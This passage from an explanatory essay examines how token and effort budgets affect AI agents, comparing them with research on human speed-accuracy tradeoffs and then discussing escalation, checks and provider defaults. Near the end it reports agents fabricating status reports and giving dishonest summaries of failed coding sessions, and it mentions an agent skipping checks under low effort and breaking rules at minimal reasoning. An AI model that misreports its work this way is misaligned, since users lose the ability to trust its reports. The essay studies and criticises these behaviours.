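provided that every period lasts longer than L. When updates come every eight seconds, a stream lasts 480 seconds and has about 23 such periods on average. With Astra's median of 2.35 seconds, the formula gives 89%, close to the 87.5% that Lin and Wang measured. Jev managed 61.6% at that pace. Its overall lead comes from the fastest streams, and if the average starts at one-second updates instead of half-second ones, Astra and both versions of Terra overtake it.

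A fast model and a slow one can also work together. Perplexity's Decider scored 63.4% alone and 69.5% when Astra corrected it, the best result of any system. Lin and Wang got these figures by combining separate recordings, so the scores don't reflect any delay from running both models at once. Such a pair also needs a rule for corrections that arrive late. With updates every second, Jev corrected by Terra at low effort scored 56.7% when slow answers were not allowed to replace answers based on newer information, and 49.4% when they were.

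Astra's accuracy was 99.9% when time is ignored, which shows that it lost because its answers were late rather than careless. Its requests counted time in ticks without giving the length of a tick in seconds, so they gave it no reason to rush. If a model that was told the length of a tick answered sooner but made more errors even with time ignored, haste would explain the extra errors.

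## How closely budget cuts resemble human time pressure

Psychologists have studied how people trade accuracy for speed for over a century, so they have ways of telling hasty errors from other errors. In a review of this work, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) dates the first evidence of the trade-off in choices to 1911. Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied regularly with the time they took. Later researchers found the same trade-off in monkeys, in bumblebees, and in ants looking for a new nest.

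One average time and one accuracy score reveal little about a person's ability, since the same person could have gone faster with more errors or slower with fewer. Wayne Wickelgren made this argument in a 1977 paper that Heitz draws on. Testing people at several speeds and plotting their accuracy against time solves the problem. Heitz and a colleague, Engle, did this with a task in which people named the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. At the shortest times, people with good and poor working memory did equally badly. Those with good working memory improved faster as the time increased, but the others had caught up by the longest times, so a test with only the longest deadline would not have shown the difference.

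### Evidence that builds to a threshold

Most explanations of the trade-off assume that people collect evidence until they have enough to commit to an answer. The idea comes from statistics developed during the Second World War. An inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods can test items one at a time and stop as soon as the results are clear enough. On average, this takes fewer tests than any other method with the same error rates.

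The diffusion model applies this to quick choices between two options. Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots, some drifting to one side and the rest moving at random, and has to name the direction of the drift. Let x be the evidence so far, with positive values favouring the correct answer. It starts at zero and rises by v per second on average, while noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person answers when x reaches either a or −a, and reaching −a produces an error. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), give the results:

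error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here exp(y) means e to the power y, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. The decision time leaves out the moments that the person needs to see the dots and press a key. With v and s both set to 1, the formulas give:

| Threshold a | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 s | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1.36 s | 5% |
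| 1 | 0.76 s | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 s | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 s | 38% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds 10 percentage points to the error rate. Lowering it further to 0.5 adds another 15 points but saves less than half as much time, about half a second. A penalty on tokens produces a similar curve in language models, where the first savings add few errors and later ones add many.

A rise in errors doesn't by itself show that someone hurried. If the threshold stays at 1 but the dots become harder to read, so that the drift v falls to 0.5, errors also rise to 27%, but the mean decision time goes up to 0.92 seconds instead of down to 0.23. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, use this difference to separate the two causes. They explain the effect of telling people to favour speed by a change in the threshold alone, and the effect of a harder stimulus by a change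 in drift. Heitz notes that some researchers now think speed pressure also alters how strongly the brain responds to the evidence.

A low threshold can be sensible. Suppose a person earns a point for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. With a one-second pause between trials, a threshold of 0.5 gives about 36 right answers a minute, and a threshold of 1 gives 30. With a five-second pause, the higher threshold does better, giving 9.2 right answers a minute compared with 8.4, because rushing saves only a small part of each trial. In experiments, many people become quicker and less accurate when the pauses shorten, even though nobody tells them to hurry.

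### Stopping and being stopped

With a lower threshold, people still choose when to stop. In response-signal experiments, they must wait for a cue that comes at an unpredictable moment and then answer at once. The diffusion model assumes that they pick whichever side the evidence favours at that moment, T. Their error rate is then

error rate = Φ(−(v/s) × √T)

where Φ(y) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below y. For a cue at 0.76 seconds, this gives 19% errors, compared with 12% for people who take the same time on average but choose when to stop. At 0.23 seconds, the figures are 32% and 27%. People who choose for themselves do better because they answer quickly when the evidence is clear and keep watching when it isn't.

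The same ordering appeared in Zeng and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B. At a similar average length, it was about twice as accurate when it could stop by itself as under a hard cap. That gap is far larger than the diffusion model would predict. It also seems larger than the gap in humans. Heitz describes an experiment in which the same people worked under deadlines and under response signals, and the two curves agreed well, with somewhat lower accuracy under the signals. The gap is probably smaller in humans because a person who has watched some dots can always press a key, whereas a language model cut off mid-reasoning may leave no answer.

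An older theory of human haste fits hard caps better. In the 1960s, Ollman suggested that hurried people mix fast guesses with full decisions, and go faster by guessing more often. If guesses take 0.2 seconds and are right half the time, and full decisions take 0.8 seconds and are always right, an equal mix averages 0.5 seconds and 75% accuracy. The truncation formula for hard caps has the same form, and the cap determines the mix of finished responses and forced guesses.

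Psychologists have largely abandoned this mixture as a complete account of people. In 1973, Reed used response signals to prevent fast guesses and found that accuracy still rose with time, so people must have been answering from partial evidence. For language models, the better description depends on how the tester collects the answer. When the reasoning and the answer share one cap, the mixture fits well. When a second call asks for an answer based on the unfinished reasoning, as in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, accuracy rises gradually, much as it did in Reed's experiment.

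The timing of errors can also distinguish the cases. Ratcliff and McKoon report that people's wrong answers are usually faster than their right ones when the instructions stress speed, and slower when they stress accuracy. An unannounced cap should produce slow errors however tight it is, because it cuts off the longest responses.

### What else changes when people hurry

Ratcliff and McKoon restrict their model to decisions that people make in a single step, usually within about 1.5 seconds, and exclude reasoning tasks. An agent's work has many steps, so research on longer human decisions is a better guide to it.

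In their classic 1988 study, *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose among gambles. The details of each gamble stayed hidden until the person opened them on a screen, so the researchers could follow what each person looked at and in what order. Under moderate time pressure, people mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. Under severe pressure, they also changed strategy, comparing the gambles one feature at a time instead of evaluating each gamble as a whole.

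This helps because a thorough method can run out of time before it covers every option. Someone choosing among four flats on five features, for example, might have time to look up only eight of the 20 facts. If they studied one flat at a time, they would learn all five facts about the first, three about the second and none about the other two. If they compared all four on rent and location instead, they would know the two most important things about each. In their computer simulations, Payne and colleagues likewise found that simple rules could beat a thorough method that ran out of time. Qwen3-8B's direct answers beat its reasoning under a tight cap for the same reason.

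Quick strategies can also cause errors. In *Rapid Responding Increases Belief Bias* (2005), Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Under a short time limit, people relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. They seem to have used a different, easier test, whereas a lower threshold would have made them apply the same test more erratically.

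Neither experiment measured skipped checks. The closest evidence from ordinary work is about hand washing. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (2015), Hengchen Dai, Katherine Milkman and colleagues analysed records for more than 4,000 staff in 35 hospitals. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points between the beginning and end of a typical 12-hour shift, and fell further when the work was more intense. Like an agent's last test run, hand washing takes time, and skipping it usually has no visible effect. But staff also get tired over 12 hours, so the average decline isn't a measure of time pressure. The steeper fall during intense work is better evidence of its effect.

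Working faster sometimes causes no measurable loss of accuracy. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), gave 20 computer-based cases to 204 Canadian doctors in training. They told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes and the other to be careful and thorough. The quick group spent 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right, while the careful group spent 89 seconds and got 45.0% right. The groups came from different years and the pressure was mild, but the result fits the flat part of the trade-off curve, where extra time barely improves accuracy. Language models similarly lose almost no accuracy on easy maths problems when they reason less.

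### Human counterparts of the four methods

Effort settings have a close precedent in an experiment by Swensson and Edwards, who controlled how people balanced speed and accuracy by paying them D − k × time for a correct answer and −k × time for a wrong one. With D set to 1, this is the same as the reward described at the start, which deducts a fixed amount per token, except that the deduction is per second. People learned the balance over many trials during the experiment, whereas a language model learns several balances in training and the user then selects one.

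| Method used on an agent | Nearest human case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap, unannounced | Working freely until an unexpected signal demands an answer | A cut-off language model may leave no answer |
| Effort setting | Practice with pay that falls as time passes | The language model had its practice before the user's task began |
| Countdown | A known deadline with a clock in view | A person also has some sense of time without the clock |
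| Stated deadline | An instruction to hurry, with no timer | A one-token answer takes the same processing whatever the instruction |

The human counterpart of a hard cap is a method called response-time titration. People answer whenever they are ready, but on some trials a signal arrives first and they must respond immediately. They can't predict which trials will have the signal, so they begin every trial the same way. An agent that doesn't know about its cap likewise begins a task the same way whether or not it will be cut off, so any errors the cap adds aren't evidence of carelessness.

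According to Heitz, spoken instructions are the most common method in human experiments and have large effects, but they are imprecise because people interpret them differently and tend to drift back towards their usual pace. Many experiments ask for both speed and accuracy, which the psychologist Ward Edwards considered contradictory. Language models will respond to prompts with such instructions. When Wang and colleagues added a line about being in a hurry to their prompts, responses to easy questions became only about a tenth shorter.

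A time limit also includes time not spent deciding. For people, this is the time it takes to see the dots and press the key. For a language model, it includes preparing and sending the request. *Late but Valuable* started the clock in most of its tests when the request was sent. In a version that started the clock when a laboratory measurement became available, preparation and pacing alone made at least 96.5% of answers miss a 2.1-second deadline, with or without thinking. Those misses were unrelated to how carefully the model worked.

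### Curves, checks and strategies compared

Psychologists usually fit the human speed-accuracy curve with an exponential approach to a limit. Very fast answers are no better than chance, and after that each equal increase in time closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. The averages in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* don't quite follow this pattern. Without thinking, the language models scored 23.8 points below their best result, and 500 tokens of thinking roughly halved that gap to 11.7. At 2,000 tokens the gap was 4.1 points, but it would have been about 1.5 if every further 500 tokens had halved it again.

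The long tail in the language models' curves probably comes from averaging over easy and hard questions. Experiments with dots or letters repeat almost the same problem hundreds of times, so their curves are cleaner. People might produce the same long tail if they took an exam of mixed difficulty under various time limits, in which case the difference would come from the tests.

It remains unclear whether agents at low effort cut checking more than their other work. Dai and colleagues likewise recorded one precaution and not the rest of the hospital staff's work, so their data can't show whether staff dropped precautions before other tasks. It is reasonable to expect both people and agents to drop steps whose absence nobody notices at the time, but nobody has measured whether they do so to the same extent.

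Agents don't always change strategy the way people do under time pressure. Payne's hurried participants looked at less information, whereas GPT-5.6-luna made about four times as many model calls with its reasoning off as at low effort. But a deadline restricts everything a person does, while switching off reasoning doesn't limit how many actions an agent can take. A fairer human comparison would be someone who can't stop to plan but has unlimited time to try things, and who might well resort to trial and error too.

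A tight step limit or total-token limit is closer to a deadline because it covers actions as well as thinking. But the agent can only choose a shorter method in response if it knows about the limit. People can learn a limit from the pace of the work, although Heitz reports that even the most responsive may need 20 trials to settle and some never adjust. An agent that starts each job with an empty context has no earlier trials to learn from. GPT-5.1 failed to close negotiations in time when it knew the limit but couldn't see the clock. This has no close parallel in the laboratory tasks, where people learn after each trial, from a tone or an on-screen message, whether they were too slow.

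Stress is the hardest point to compare. A deadline can make a person anxious as well as short of time, and the diffusion model has no separate term for anxiety. The "desperate" activity that Anthropic found in Claude may be a counterpart, but its role in ordinary work under a small budget is unknown. A lower decision threshold or a cut-off can increase errors without either anxiety or "desperate" activity.

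### Why similar costs don't mean similar haste

The study by de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues is the best-known evidence that people and reasoning models think alike in some respect. MIT News reports that both worked least on arithmetic and hardest on the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees coloured grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to a new grid. Fedorenko called the convergence "really quite striking", since the models' developers don't aim to make them work as people do.

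Such a match could break down under pressure. Suppose three puzzles take an unhurried person 10, 20 and 40 seconds and a language model 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, so that the times and token counts are exactly proportional. If the person is then limited to 20 seconds per puzzle and the model to 2,000 tokens, the person might lower their threshold for answering the third puzzle and give an answer that is right 70% of the time. The model might reason exactly as before, hit the limit and return nothing. The match measured without limits would be the same even if the model responded to the limit as the person did.

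Part of a match between people and models can also come from reading time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and the time people took, so it removed the effect of length before comparing people with models.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed de Varda's data and found that people and language models differ in how long they keep going. The main comparison used 400 ARC puzzles and 4,091 human attempts. The language models again tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the language models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

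Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The language models' failed attempts contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of similar length. Results for intuitive reasoning were similar, though less certain for people. On a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analysed each group separately.

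These data can't show how one person or one language model behaves over repeated attempts. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, and a weaker model may both write more and fail more. The human records don't identify the participants, so the people who persisted may simply have been more able or more motivated.

If the difference is real, a limit loose enough to affect only the longest attempts at each puzzle would cut off many of the people who were about to succeed, while the language models it stopped would mostly have failed anyway. Finding that the same puzzles take both people and models longer would not reveal this. A much tighter limit would also cut off language models' successful attempts, as it did in the tests of hard caps.

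Hu and Wang also liken a trained reasoning model to a skilled person whose performance has become largely automatic and therefore insensitive to time pressure. That would explain why changing the effort level left the match with human times intact, but the setting applied little pressure on some of their tasks, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. Long reasoning is evidently not enough to produce this match. In earlier work they cite, language models trained to copy the reasoning of stronger ones still wrote at length, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

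### Hurrying people and agents on the same task

Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated runs of the same language model on the same problem, and collecting the final answer the same way each time. This would measure how much extra reasoning helps the model. Testing directly whether budget cuts resemble human time pressure would require people to do the same work under equally severe limits.

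A suitable task would be correcting a small set of accounts on a computer, with access to the original invoices. Half the sets could contain an error that can be found only by checking the invoices. Researchers would first let people and agents work without a limit, and record the median time people took and the median total tokens agents used on each set. They would then randomly assign limits of 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of those medians. Half of each group would see how much time or how many tokens they had left, and the rest would be stopped without warning. At the limit, everyone would have to submit an answer, and agents would have a separate token allowance for writing it.

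The log of opened invoices, not the agent's reasoning text, would measure checking. If agents hurry as people do, both should show the same effects at similar fractions of their normal budget. Accuracy should fall along similar curves. Participants who can see the limit should open fewer invoices from early in the task, while those who can't see it should work normally until they are stopped. Wrong answers should also become quicker relative to right ones when the limit is visible. If the agents lost accuracy only on sets they had no time to finish, the cut-off would explain the loss better than hurrying.

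The main comparison does not need many attempts. If a limit reduced the share of attempts with an invoice check from 60% to 45%, about 170 attempts under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The human group would need more attempts if each person did several sets, because people who check invoices in one set tend to check them in the others.

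## Choosing budgets for deployed agents

Few people who deploy agents can run experiments like these before each job. But if a program can check whether the finished work is correct, they don't need to guess how much effort a task requires. The agent can try the task at low effort and repeat it at high effort only if the work fails the check, a policy known as escalation after failure.

Suppose an attempt costs c at low effort and C at high effort, and low effort succeeds on a share p of tasks. Then

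average cost of escalation = c + (1 − p) × C

Trying low effort first and escalating to high effort only when it fails costs c + (1 − p)C on average, where c and C are the costs of low and high effort and p is the probability that low effort succeeds. This is less than C, the cost of always using high effort, when c / C < p. If the costs are 1 and 3 and low effort succeeds 60% of the time, escalation costs 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 on average, compared with 3. If low effort succeeded only 30% of the time, escalation would cost 3.1 on average, more than always using high effort.

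The formula uses the average high-effort cost for retries, but tasks that need a retry are usually harder. Suppose high effort costs 2 on the tasks that low effort can solve and 4.5 on the rest. The average high-effort cost is still 3, but escalation now costs 1 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.8, so the saving falls from 27% to 7%. Escalation avoids only the high-effort runs on tasks that low effort solves, so a developer should compare the cost of those runs with the cost of all the low-effort attempts.

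### The evidence for escalation

Sun and colleagues tested the policy on their recorded runs. They started each task at the model's lowest effort level with reasoning on and moved to the highest after a failure, counting the cost of both attempts. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks this way than at the highest level alone. GPT-5.6-sol rose from 83.0% to 88.6% at 17.4% lower cost. Four models, however, became more expensive:

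| Model | Change in model charges | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

Inkling failed most of the tasks at low effort, so it had to repeat them. GLM-5.2 has no low setting, so its first attempt was already at high. DeepSeek's total cost was 188.3% of the cost of running every task at max. Retries can account for at most 100 points of that, which leaves at least 88 for the first attempts, so its low-effort runs can't have been much cheaper than its max-effort ones.

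The policy did better on the other benchmarks. It cut costs for every model on the AIME and GPQA questions, with median savings of 25.3% and 41.5% respectively, and for seven of the eight models on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

Part of the rise in success comes from the method. Sun and colleagues assumed a perfect check, so the policy kept every low-effort success and added whatever high effort could solve. It also got two attempts, while the high-effort policy got one. They made a fairer comparison, with two attempts for each policy, using published runs from the DeepSWE software tasks. With GPT-5.6-sol, low effort followed by extra-high solved 76.8% of tasks at $3.80 each, and two attempts at extra-high solved 79.9% at $6.04. Each additional success from starting at extra-high therefore cost about $73. With GPT-5.6-luna, it cost less than a dollar because low effort almost never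 worked.

Escalation is the better choice for most models when the user's time is valued at the average US wage. But it can make some users wait much longer than the average. If low effort takes two minutes and succeeds 60% of the time, and high effort takes six minutes, escalation averages 4.4 minutes, but four jobs in ten take eight. Someone who needs the result within seven minutes should start at high effort. The wage-based estimate also leaves out tool running time, which a retry may double.

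### Faulty checks and actions that can't be undone

Suppose high effort solves 75% of tasks overall, including half of those that low effort fails. With the earlier costs and a perfect check, escalation succeeds on 80% of tasks. If the check catches only half the failures, success falls to 70%, which is worse than always using high effort. The cost also falls, from 2.2 to 1.6, because the agent retries fewer tasks, so a developer who tracked only cost could mistake this for an improvement. In this example, the check must catch three-quarters of the failures for escalation to match the success rate of always using high effort.

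Few deployed agents have a check as reliable as a benchmark's grader. An agent's own statement that it has finished is a poor substitute, as the patient-advocacy cases showed. A check can also reject good work, and the developer then pays for a retry that may be worse than the original.

Escalation is also unsafe when the first attempt can do something irreversible. Sun and colleagues gave each retry a fresh start, but a second attempt can't unsend an email or recover a payment. If the costs in the original example are in dollars, escalation saves $0.80 per task. If low effort makes a harmful, irreversible mistake two percentage points more often than high effort, that saving is outweighed once the average mistake costs more than $40, which one wrong refund could easily exceed.

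A developer can avoid much of this risk by having the agent work on a copy or prepare a draft. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests a prompt that makes the agent do all the preparatory work before asking for approval, so the user approves a concrete result just before the agent publishes or deploys it. OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers change the effort level mid-conversation on some models, so an agent could draft at low effort and review the draft at high effort before sending it.

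### Letting the agent choose

Letting the agent choose its own level would be simpler, but when Sun and colleagues asked models to pick the lowest level they believed would work for a task, their choices had no consistent advantage over random ones. This isn't surprising, since task descriptions rarely include the problems that make the work difficult, and agents are poor at predicting how many tokens they will need even after they have started.

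Anthropic advises people to leave Claude Code at its default effort level for most tasks and to treat effort as a general preference for a type of work. That is reasonable for someone who can't check results automatically. Using the same level for similar jobs also lets them learn from the results, which would be hard to compare if the level changed with each job.

### Keeping budget back for checks

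A developer can also reserve part of the budget for checking. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared this with giving the model a larger budget from the start, using Qwen3-4B on the MATH-500 problems. The same model checked an answer with at least two tests, such as substituting it back into the equations. A selective version used a small trained model to predict when a check would help.

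| Policy | Accuracy | Average tokens used | Right answers spoiled, as a share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt up to 4,096 tokens, no check | 59.0% | 4,313 | None |
| The same, always checked | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| The same, checked selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| First attempt up to 8,192 tokens, no check | 76.0% | 5,124 | None |

Selective checking beat constant checking, but giving the first attempt a larger budget did about as well as either and used far fewer tokens. Checking mostly helped by fixing answers that the smaller budget had cut off. On the easier GSM8K problems, only 38 of 1,319 first attempts were cut off. Checking raised accuracy on those 38 from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered it on the finished attempts from 95.7% to 94.6%.

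On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, constant checking reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. It changed right answers to wrong ones on 5.9% of questions, so it must have corrected wrong answers on only about 1.8%. Dip and colleagues recommend getting the first budget right before adding checks. For developers who do add checks, a simple predictor based on signs such as a cut-off first answer works nearly as well as a trained language model.

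The model in this study reconsidered its own answers without tools. A coding agent that runs a test can learn something its reasoning didn't contain, so the results are a stronger argument against telling an agent to think again than against reserving steps for a test run. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) gives an example of telling an agent to check again. When Anthropic told a customer-support agent to "verify twice", the agent looked up the same order twice for every refund.

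Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* nevertheless recommends explicit checks on long jobs, and says that a separate agent with a fresh context tends to check work better than the agent that produced it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the developer specifies a check that could reveal an error. For coding, OpenAI suggests telling the agent to complete the required tests, then repeat or extend them only after a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern.

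A step limit can reserve steps for that check. With 50 steps, for example, the program could stop the agent from editing after step 45 and keep the last five for tests and a report. The agent might have no steps left to repair a fault, but the user would know about it.

### Stopping early and reporting what is unchecked

Stopping a hopeless run early saves tokens, but the user still needs to know what state the work is in. If the agent in the opening example had edited auth.ts and then run out of steps, a report as short as "I changed auth.ts but haven't rerun the tests" would have let someone else run them.

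Anthropic suggests telling Claude Fable 5 to compare every claim in a progress report with a tool result and to state what it hasn't verified. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to produce them, but the company doesn't publish the rates.

OpenAI and Google's *Gemini thinking* both warn that a response can reach a hard token cap while the model is still reasoning, so the customer pays for the reasoning and may see no answer. Their systems label such responses "incomplete", and the developer's program should treat them as unfinished. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its models. Google advises people who want to save money to lower the thinking level instead of setting a small cap.

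The program can also write part of the report itself. The trajectory shows whether the agent ran any tests after its last edit and whether they passed, so a few lines of code can add "tests not run since the last change" to the result. This works even when the cap has stopped the agent or the agent's summary is wrong.

A countdown may help the agent save room for its report, but it can also lead the agent to stop early. Anthropic says that in very long conversations Fable 5 occasionally cuts its work short or suggests a new session, most often when it sees a count of its remaining tokens. The company recommends hiding the count where possible, or telling the model that plenty of context remains. A developer should tell the model this only when it is true. If the run will probably reach its limit, hiding the count makes an orderly finish less likely.

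### What the providers recommend

In guidance Anthropic published in September 2026, Martin says that effort can be set too high or too low. If it is too high, Claude keeps deliberating after it has run out of useful evidence, which costs more and can make the answer worse. If it is too low, Claude may skip a check it would normally run and answer from the first search result when it needed the third, and Martin warns that the result still "looks finished".

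His figures also show that no effort level suits every job. On 50 very hard coding tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 a task and 30.9% at max for $19.00. Each solved task therefore cost about $47 at low effort and $61 at max, so low effort is better value only if solving about a third as many tasks is acceptable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, moving Fable 5.1 from the next-highest level to max cost 46% more and raised its score by about half a point, which was within the noise.

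OpenAI suggests medium effort for most work and extra-high only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Google recommends minimal or low thinking for looking up facts and classifying text, and the maximum for advanced coding and multi-step planning. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* adds that the levels are relative guidelines and don't guarantee a specific number of tokens.

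This advice is mostly based on task difficulty, although OpenAI also recommends high effort for high-value work. Difficulty is an incomplete guide because a mistake on an easy task, such as copying a bank account number into a payment form, can still be serious.

When an agent makes a mistake, Anthropic suggests first checking whether it had clear instructions and the right information. If it did, but skipped a file or didn't run the tests, Anthropic suggests raising the effort. If it did the work properly and still got the answer wrong, a more capable model is more likely to help. This is a sensible place to start, but users can't tell from one mistake whether higher effort would have prevented it.

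### Defaults that change without notice

Many people never change the default budget, as Claude Code's lower default showed, so whoever sets it often chooses for them. Upgrading the model can change the default without anyone editing a setting. According to Anthropic, requests with no stated effort ran at high on Claude Opus 5 but run at medium on Opus 5.5. Even an explicit effort level can mean a different amount of thinking after an upgrade, as it does between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

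Anthropic therefore recommends testing several levels again after an upgrade. OpenAI tells developers moving to GPT-6 to keep their current level where the new model supports it. That level is a convenient starting point, but developers still need to test it.

Defaults also differ between products. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives extra-high as the model's default in Claude Code, but the same model defaulted to high for developers who called it directly. Software between the developer and the model can also change the level. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, says that its shared effort setting turns every level except low into high on Gemini 3 models. In Inspect, the testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a request for max effort becomes extra-high on OpenAI models older than GPT-5.6. Developers should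 record both the setting they requested and the one that reaches the model.

Users need some of this information too. Anthropic marks each model's recommended effort level as "Default" in the Claude app's menu, but the label doesn't show what users would lose at the next level down. A provider that lowers a default could publish the agent's success rates at the old and new levels, along with how often it skipped required checks. Finished work could also state the effort level, any limit the agent reached and the last check it ran. Otherwise, someone who receives a report from a colleague's agent can't tell whether it came from a quick pass.

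### Testing the setting that will run

Test results at high effort are a poor guide to how an agent will perform at low effort. The test should use the same model, effort level, limits, prompt and connecting software as the real job, and include some sessions as long as the ones users will have.

Testing a budget also requires enough runs. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) reports giving one model a coding task and a set of maths problems, with three runs of each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks, and only the time changed. Saxton notes that this shows what can happen on small tasks, but not how often. If each low-effort run had a 10% chance of a fault, all six would still be flawless about half the time. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 runs without a fault.

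Developers should hold back some of the test tasks when choosing a setting, then use them to check the choice. Martin describes an automated search that tried cheaper models, lower effort and revised prompts on a customer-support benchmark. The final combination scored 98.9% on the tickets used in the search but 90.5% on 14 new ones. It still beat the original setup, which scored 78.6% on the new tickets and cost about five times as much, though 14 tickets are too few to estimate the difference in accuracy reliably.

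Comparing cost per run can also lead a developer to choose the wrong setting. Slides from UT Austin recommend adding up the charges for the model and tools, waiting, human review and rework, then dividing by the number of results that pass a quality check. Suppose a low-effort run costs $0.50 in model charges and passes 80% of the time, a high-effort run costs $1 and passes 90%, and a person spends $5 worth of time reviewing each. Each accepted result then costs $6.88 at low effort and $6.67 at high effort, even though the high-effort model charges are double. This measure still counts faulty work that passes review as accepted, so the developer should also inspect a sample of accepted results.

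### Responsibility for errors on a small budget

Suppose an agent at low effort refunds a customer the wrong amount. To find out whether the effort setting contributed, the developer can rerun the case on a copy of the system, perhaps 20 times at low effort and 20 at high. If the agent makes the mistake 12 times at low effort and twice at high, the setting is a cause. If it makes the mistake 12 times at low effort and 11 at high, the developer should look for another cause, such as an unclear refund policy.

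An effort setting can cause errors and still be a reasonable choice. If low effort saves $1 on each of 1,000 jobs and causes five more errors costing $20 each, it saves $900 overall. But the company keeps the $1,000 while its customers may bear the $100, so it should at least correct the errors at its own expense.

The person who chose the budget should be responsible for the errors it causes, to the extent that they knew the risk or could have found it out. A user who picks low effort after a clear warning has accepted some of the risk, but users can't accept risks that were kept from them, such as a step limit the developer hid or a lower default whose effects the provider didn't disclose. Saxton asks whether anyone has seen a purchasing or safety review that considers how much thinking each task needs. Such a review would also be a good place to name the person responsible for the setting.

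An agent that says it has tested its work when it hasn't has a separate fault. A larger budget might prevent the false statement, because the agent would then run the tests. But a small budget doesn't excuse it, since the agent still had enough budget to say that the tests hadn't run. A false report also does harm of its own by persuading the user not to check.

How often agents give false reports of their work depends heavily on the model. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding sessions 65.2% of the time, and Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. The model's maker is therefore the obvious one to hold responsible for most false reports. Whoever writes the prompt can share the blame, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew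 were false.

### Should the agent slow down by itself?

People who set budgets may object that a well-aimed agent should slow down or ask for help when the stakes are high, whatever its effort level. Trained effort settings leave some room for this. Claude can think at length about a hard problem at low effort, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answers could change the outcome.

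The simple reward described at the start gives every correct answer the same value, whether a mistake would leave a typo or erase a database. If a correct answer is worth V instead of 1, the agent should keep working until the next token adds less than λ / V to its chance of being right. In the invented example, with a penalty λ of 3 points per thousand tokens, the agent stopped after 4,605 tokens with an 84% chance of being right. If the answer mattered 100 times as much, it should continue to about 13,800 tokens, where its chance is almost 90%. More thinking can't raise the chance above 90% in this example, so the agent should then ask someone who knows more.

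An agent can do this only if it knows the stakes and has permission to ask. A hard cap may stop it before it can ask. Developers can also discourage questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish prompts for doing so. OpenAI's prompt tells GPT-6 to favour action and infer what the user wants, except when a step is destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's prompt tells Fable 5 that nobody is watching and that asking will block the work, but applies this only to reversible actions within the original request.

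Model makers should train agents to be more careful when mistakes would be more serious, but deployers can't yet rely on agents to do this. In the patient-advocacy cases, Muse Spark 1.2 broke rules far more often at its minimal reasoning setting. Deployers often know things the agent doesn't, such as which account pays the staff. They can require a person's approval for any transfer from that account, and have the payment system enforce the rule so that it applies however little the agent thinks.
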